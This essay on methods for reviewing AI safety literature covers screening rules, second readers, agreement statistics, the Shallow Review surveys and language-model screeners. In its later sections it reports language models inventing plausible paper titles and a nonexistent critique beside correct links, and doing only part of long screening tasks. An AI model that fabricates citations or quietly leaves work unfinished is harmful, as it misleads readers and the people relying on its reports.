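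Gøtzsche found both papers using the team's own search term, so the plan already included the synonym. The team may have run the search differently, or a screener may have discarded the papers along with many irrelevant ones, such as those about reference genomes. Gøtzsche does not establish which happened. A list of exclusions would help, because the two papers would appear on it if someone had rejected them after reading the abstracts. Their absence would suggest that the search had missed them or that someone had rejected them by title alone.

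Gøtzsche could make his check only because the team had published its protocol. The other rules also let strangers find a reviewer's mistakes, but they can't guarantee that the reviewer follows them. A list of exclusions contains only works the reviewer found, so it can't reveal a literature they missed.

### Whether a narrative review needs these rules

Some health researchers think rules for where to search and what to include receive too much credit. Greenhalgh, Thorne and Malterud (2018), in *Time to challenge the spurious hierarchy of systematic over narrative reviews?*, argue that systematic and narrative reviews have different purposes. Systematic reviews summarise data on narrow questions, while narrative reviews interpret and criticise a body of work to deepen readers' understanding.

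Greenhalgh and colleagues were responding partly to Faggion and colleagues, who surveyed medical journals and assumed that systematic reviews were better than other reviews. Greenhalgh and colleagues point out that leading journals don't publish as if this were so. In the survey, the share of reviews that were systematic ranged from 0% in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 72% in *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

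Greenhalgh and colleagues mainly argue that a careful search doesn't make the question a good one. Systematic reviewers may reduce thousands of studies to a handful before thinking about what these mean together. For example, one of them found 32 systematic reviews on monitoring heart failure patients at a distance, 7 reviews of those reviews and 6 very large trials. Almost all recommended more trials of the same kind. Her own interpretive review found neglected questions about patients' other illnesses, their priorities and the way hospitals work.

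Reviewers of reward hacking research could make the same mistake by collecting every experiment on whether a training method lowers the rate of cheating, without asking whether the tests can detect the kind of cheating people fear most. A thoughtful essay with 30 references could therefore be more useful than a complete list of 300.

Greenhalgh and colleagues concede that narrative reviewers may "cherry pick" evidence to support a view, but argue that a good reviewer deliberately selects works according to what matters for the decision at hand. This is a fair defence of selection, but unless the reviewer explains the choices, readers can't tell whether they were deliberate or just reflect what the reviewer happened to read. The forum writers who left out Krueger's lab did so because they didn't know enough about it, not because they judged its work unimportant.

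Greenhalgh and colleagues also call it misleading for guides to urge narrative reviewers to start with an explicit search strategy and strict inclusion criteria. They are right that strict criteria could spoil an interpretive review, because its author may discover what matters only while reading. But an author can disclose a search without letting it decide what the review includes. Greenhalgh and colleagues also say that readers should be able to understand why an interpreter chose a particular perspective and selection process, which requires some disclosure.

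*Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees* is a narrative review that combines philosophy with studies of how committees work, but it still documents its search strategy and its criteria for including and excluding sources. It is not a systematic review because it draws on literatures with incompatible methods, aims to build a framework instead of averaging results, and includes traditions that proceed by argument. These reasons would also apply to much of AI safety.

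Someone writing a narrative review of reward hacking could disclose the essentials in a paragraph: "I learned this subject on LessWrong. I searched Scopus, arXiv and three forums with the terms in the appendix, and followed references from five works in each community. I found 240 relevant works and discuss the 60 that best explain why current fixes fail. The other 180 are listed in the appendix." The reviewer can still choose which works to discuss, and a reader who suspects favouritism can look at the other 180.

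## Who applies the rules: second readers, outside experts and language models

A good inclusion rule settles most cases, but someone still has to apply it to the borderline ones. Suppose a review of reward hacking includes only works that add a result, method, argument or example that a reader could use. A forum post offers a new thought experiment that resembles an older one, and a conference paper changes one step in a known training method. A forum writer may see at once why the thought experiment matters but consider the paper a trivial variation. A machine learning professor may reach the opposite judgments, and both would be following the rule.

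The rule does limit the effect of an author's bias. Suppose the search finds 60 clearly qualifying works and 50 borderline ones from each community. If the author accepts 40 borderline works from their own community and 20 from the other, the review will contain 100 works from the author's community and 80 from the other. The author's community then makes up only about 56% of the review, even though the author accepted twice as many of its borderline works.

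### What a second screener catches

A second person who applies the same rule independently will disagree about some of these works, and the two can then discuss them. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, measured the benefit of a second reader in a randomised trial. Their 280 participants worked on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where volunteers sort medical research. After a training exercise, each participant used fixed criteria to screen abstracts on either a drug treatment or a public health question. Gartlehner and colleagues compared the resulting 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract, with the selections in two published systematic reviews.

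Single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. But pairs correctly rejected 68.7% of the irrelevant studies, compared with 79.2% for single screeners.

*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* gives estimates that help show how much time this improvement takes: 0.9 minutes per abstract and 7 minutes per full text for each reviewer. If a search returned 1,000 abstracts, of which 50 were relevant, a single screener with the trial's error rates would find about 43 of them and a pair would find about 49. The second person would spend 15 hours on the abstracts. The pair would also pass on about 105 more works for someone to read in full, which would take another 12 hours. Adding the second person would therefore take about 27 hours in total and find five or six more relevant works. Forum posts would probably take longer, because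 many have no abstract.

Individual screeners differ widely in how many relevant studies they miss. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) covers four earlier evaluations in which nine people carried out 23 single screenings. The screenings missed between 0% and 58% of the relevant studies, with a median of 5%. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the three with less experience.

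The 58% came from a reviewer who missed 11 of 19 studies on one topic, 7 of 36 on a second and 3 of 18 on a third. Each time, losing those studies would have substantially changed the result of the meta-analysis, the calculation that combines the studies' findings. A more experienced colleague who screened the same three sets missed two, two and none, which would have changed the results little or not at all. Someone writing their first survey of AI safety may well have less experience than the first reviewer, who had a master's degree in public health and more than two years of screening experience.

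Both reviewers did best on the third topic, which had the narrowest question, covering one population, one intervention and one pathogen. Waffenschmidt and colleagues suggest that a vague question leaves more to the screener's interpretation. "Which works are about AI safety?" is much vaguer than any question in their sample.

A later study from the same team, *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, tested single screening with software that ranks the search results and found a similar rate of missed studies. It also notes that screeners may hear about a missed study in other ways during the project, so the final loss may be smaller. An AI safety author will also hear about missed works, but mostly from people in their own community.

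Gartlehner and colleagues and Waffenschmidt and colleagues both conclude that single screening doesn't meet the requirements of a systematic review but may be acceptable for a rapid review, which gives up some reliability for speed. Waffenschmidt and colleagues add that the screener should be experienced. The same compromise seems reasonable for a single author in AI safety who describes the review accurately.

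Raza (2026), in *Three decades of coronary intravascular ultrasound and optical coherence tomography*, reviews research on two ways of imaging heart arteries from the inside. Raza screened everything alone and lists this as a limitation. Nobody has published a statistical map of the research on ultrasound, the older method, according to what Raza calls the review's clearest finding. Single screening is especially risky for claims that something doesn't exist, because one wrongly rejected paper would refute them. The risk was probably small here, since Raza's PubMed search for such maps returned only nine records. An AI safety reviewer who calls a topic neglected after rejecting 1,500 titles without a second reader takes a much larger risk.

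### Two screeners with the same blind spot

These studies count a work as missed only if somebody else found it. In three of the four evaluations that Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected, the correct answer was whatever two screeners agreed on. If both had rejected a relevant study, it would not appear in the figures.

The trial's figures suggest that most misses were one person's mistake. Single screeners missed 13.4% of the relevant studies. If a pair keeps every study that either person wants, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair should miss 0.134 × 0.134, or 1.8%. The pairs actually missed 2.5%, which is not much more.

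Two forum writers may make much more similar mistakes about academic papers. Suppose each rejects 30% of the relevant ones. Together they would miss 9% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 30% if they rejected the same papers.

Reviewers often report how well two screeners agree as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance. In an invented example, a forum writer screens 50 forum posts and 50 academic papers, all borderline, and accepts 30 posts and 10 papers. A colleague from the forum accepts the same 10 papers and 27 of the same posts, plus 3 other posts. A professor accepts the same 10 papers and 15 of the same posts, plus 20 other papers.

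| | Forum writer and forum colleague | Forum writer and professor |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 37 | 25 |
| Only the forum writer accepts | 3 | 15 |
| Only the second screener accepts | 3 | 20 |
| Both reject | 57 | 40 |
| Observed agreement | 94% | 65% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 51% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.29 |

The chance figure depends on how often each person accepts a work. The forum writer and the colleague each accept 40%. If they chose at random at that rate, they would both accept 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the works and both reject 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so they would agree on 52%. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.88.

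The two forum writers rejected the same 40 academic papers, so the second screening changed nothing on the academic side, even though most readers would find their kappa of 0.88 reassuring. The professor's screening produced disagreements about 20 papers and 15 posts for the two screeners to discuss. The professor may be wrong about many of these, since kappa can't show which screener is right.

A low kappa can also mean that the rule is vague, and the pattern of disagreement helps to show which cause is more likely. The rule probably needs rewriting if each person accepts some posts and some papers that the other rejects. If the forum writer accepts more posts and the professor accepts more papers, as here, the more likely cause is their different backgrounds. Screeners should therefore report their disagreements separately for each community's works.

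### Checks that a single author can afford

Few people will screen thousands of titles for someone else's review, but a second screener may agree to screen a sample. The author should draw most of it at random from the works they rejected, because readers can't see those in the finished review. Including some accepted works keeps the second screener from guessing the author's decisions. The second screener should come from the community the author doesn't belong to.

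Suppose the author rejected 1,700 works and the second screener checks a sample of 200. At 0.9 minutes each, this takes three hours. If the second screener finds six relevant works, or 3%, the author has probably rejected about 50 relevant works in total. If the second screener finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 25 works. The sample only estimates how many relevant works the author missed. To find the rest, the author would have to go back through the rejected works, starting with the kind where mistakes were most common.

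This check covers only works the search found. The second screener also has biases, and a professor who agrees to help a forum writer is probably friendlier to the forums than most professors are.

The second screener need not be a specialist if the rule is clear and the training is adequate. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, volunteers wrongly rejected only 4 of the 109 eligible studies. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, volunteers missed 14 of 123, which the reviewers blamed on complicated eligibility rules and a training module with only five practice records. An author could likewise use a non-specialist's mistakes to find where the rule is unclear or needs more examples.

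A second quick check is to have someone else decide which of the review author's own papers to include. For an author with 20 relevant papers, this would take about two and a half hours of reading. It removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the author still chooses the judge and may choose a friend. Even a stranger might hesitate to reject the work of the person who asked for help. Removing the names and mixing in 20 similar papers by other people would make it easier for the judge to be frank, though a specialist will recognise well-known papers. The author would also still control the headings and the space each paper gets, unless they hand over those decisions too.

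The third check is an open call for omissions. It takes almost no effort to publish, and readers can point out things that the author knew but forgot. The Shallow Review is an annual forum survey. After a comment on the 2023 edition, one of its authors, technicalities, admitted forgetting concept erasure, a family of methods for removing information about a concept from a model's internal representations.

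An open call mostly reaches people who already read the author, as Krueger's complaint about the 2022 overview showed, so a lack of replies is weak evidence that the review is complete.

Asking particular people works better. The author could write to ten researchers from the other community whose work the review already cites, and ask each for the three most important works the review leaves out. Many will suggest their own papers. The author should apply the usual inclusion rule to every suggestion and publish how many came from each community, including those that failed the rule. Some of the ten will not answer, and those who do can only name works they know.

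### The Shallow Review

The Shallow Review combines a broad search with several outside checks. A single author could not copy all of this team project, but it shows how far a survey from the forum side can go beyond its writers' own reading. The first edition, in 2023, had about 200 links, the second about 300, and the third, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, about 800. The team attributes the latest increase to a more thorough search and a larger field. Stephen McAleese and his co-authors spent about an hour on each entry in 2024, and the team spent about two in 2025. They warn that they specialize in almost none of the subjects. The third edition covers the year to 30 November 2025, so a fourth on the same schedule would not be due until December 2026. A team member has said that they may replace the annual review with one they update continuously.

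The Arb Research team says it processed every arXiv paper on alignment and every Alignment Forum post for the 2025 edition. More exactly, according to the methods section, the team took arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. It also took every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post filed under "AI". Other links came from conferences, Twitter and lists that four people maintain.

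The team sensibly included "steerability" because they had noticed that some academics prefer that word. But the search still treats forum posts and arXiv papers differently. A forum post about reward misspecification becomes a candidate whatever words it uses, but an arXiv paper on the same subject becomes one automatically only if its title or abstract contains one of the three phrases or one of its authors is among the 120 listed researchers. Because the search relies on this list, papers by academics the team didn't know were less likely to become candidates.

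The review includes about 700 of the more than 2,000 links in the raw collection. The team also mention 3,300 candidate links and about 800 links in the finished review, so the share they kept could be from a fifth to two-fifths, depending on the figures used. Because they published the candidates as well as the code, a critic can examine the screening separately from the search. For example, if arXiv papers made up 60% of the candidates but only 40% of the accepted works, either those papers were less relevant or the screeners judged them more strictly.

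The review leaves out misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights, general tests of capability and security, among other subjects. The team lists these exclusions at the start, so they are scope limits. The team also says it tried to include early ideas but mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. Ideas that people have worked out only in conversation or in private documents are hard for outsiders to find, and even a search of every forum post will miss them.

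The 2025 review covers established academic subjects better than Larks's 2021 survey, which tagged only one work as robustness. Its longest list, with 57 entries, covers attempts to make current models misbehave and includes many papers on attacks that get around a model's safety training. The search doesn't account for all of the improvement, because research on attacking language models grew enormously in those four years. The list also includes *Agentic Misalignment* and an auditing tool called Petri twice each, so it contains at most 55 different works.

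The team also changed the headings. They describe the research agendas in the new edition as "less charisma-based" and more about the type of solution. This should make it easier to place work by little-known researchers, although the team still chose the categories. They had asked a language model to revise the categories to fit the papers, but the results weren't very good.

For outside checks, the team asked 10 friends in AI safety to read a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly review the parts they knew best. The team thanks 34 people by name, and the review also mentions at least half of them as researchers on one of its subjects. These researchers can easily spot a missing paper in their own area, but they also have an interest in how the review presents their work, and none of them was responsible for noticing an area that had no section.

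The group extended beyond like-minded forum writers to include Casper, who had criticised the safety community for neglecting academic interpretability research, and Jess Riedel, who had compiled the 2020 bibliography with Deibel. But a team that starts with friends and then turns to known experts will still hear mainly from people connected to its network.

These readers missed some errors. After publication, a commenter, apparently from the company AE Studio, reported that the review listed three of the company's works with correct links but plausible, made-up titles, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment". The same section also cited a critique that seemed not to exist, with a web address that looked like a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had introduced the errors and did not know how many other sections had the same problem.

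The later version gives the three correct titles and no longer lists the critique. In reply to another reader, the team said they had written the review entirely themselves and referred to their notes on where they had used language models. Those notes describe giving the models one simple task at a time, including extracting details about papers and formatting, and watching the results closely, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent the errors in this section.

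The later version still gets some details wrong. It credits *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* to Sam Marks and others in one section and to Trenton Bricken and others in another. The section on synthetic data names Haotian Jiang as first author of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, but the first author was Jiaxin Wen, whom the same section lists among the researchers on the subject. A critic who used these names to sort the references by community could assign works to the wrong one.

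### Language models as searchers and screeners

A single author would need about 75 hours to screen 5,000 abstracts at the usual human rate, so using a language model is tempting. Several people have already built such tools for AI safety, but most of the evidence on how much the tools miss comes from the people who built them.

The Arb Research team first had a language model filter the links for relevance and assign them to research agendas, but found that it made "systematic omissions". They then used the filter more cautiously and checked everything it kept by hand. This check could not recover relevant works that the filter had still discarded, and the team did not measure how many there were. They also knew of no proper study of what users call "LLM laziness", a model's tendency to do only part of a long task.

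*The Guardrail*, a free website, collects new arXiv papers every day and uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge and tag them. It also covers 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, and ranks ten papers a week by significance and novelty. Its creator says the model isn't perfect but "catches most things". To check this, someone would have to screen a sample of the rejected papers by hand. Even a perfect screener would miss forum posts that never become papers, because they don't appear in any of these sources.

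In *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a newcomer to the field describes a database of summaries written by Anthropic's Claude model. The summaries are short enough for another AI system to read them all and choose which papers are worth reading for a given problem. This could help when papers use different terms for similar things, since a model may connect "reward misspecification" with "specification gaming". But a relevant paper can be missed at either the summary or the selection step. If the summary leaves out the point that matters, the second system has no basis for choosing the paper, and a newcomer is unlikely to notice the omission.

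Language models also make different mistakes from people when they apply a rule. A tired person may reject a relevant abstract at random, and a second person will probably catch it. A model that has misunderstood the rule may reject every paper of the same kind. Running it again will then produce high agreement but little evidence that the decisions are right, as can happen with a colleague from the same forum. A different company's model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. The best available comparison with human readers of AI safety papers is Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 check, in which their initial agreement with a model on how far a paper engaged with the other field had a kappa of only 0.48. That task was harder than judging relevance, and newer models may do better.

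Language models probably favour widely cited work more in some tasks than in others. If an author asks a model to name the most important papers on reward hacking from memory, it will tend to list those mentioned often in its training data, which makes this a poor starting point for an author worried about relying on famous work. A model that screens abstracts from a finished search has less opportunity to favour famous papers, because it isn't given citation counts, but it may still recognise one and rate it more favourably. No one seems to have measured either effect for AI safety reviews.

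An author could test whether a model favours widely cited works before trusting it with the whole search. They would collect 100 relevant works by hand, 50 widely cited and 50 rarely cited, with half of each group from the forums and half from academic authors, and mix them with several hundred irrelevant ones. If the model kept 48 of the widely cited works and 38 of the others, it would have missed 4% of the first group and 24% of the second. The rarely cited works may have had less informative abstracts, so the author should repeat the test after removing the names and rewording the titles and abstracts. If the gap shrinks, the model was probably recognising famous papers. Sorting the same results by community would show whether the model missed more forum posts than academic works.

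The safest way for a single author to use a language model is as an extra reader of the works they have rejected. The author screens everything first, then asks the model to list any rejected work that might meet the rule and to give the sentence that supports including it. A false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, and the author is no worse off if the model misses something. But this saves no screening time, so an author who can't read 5,000 abstracts will have to let the model discard some of them and check a random sample of those. In either case, the author should copy every title and author's name from the work itself, because a model can give a correct link with an invented title or name beside it.
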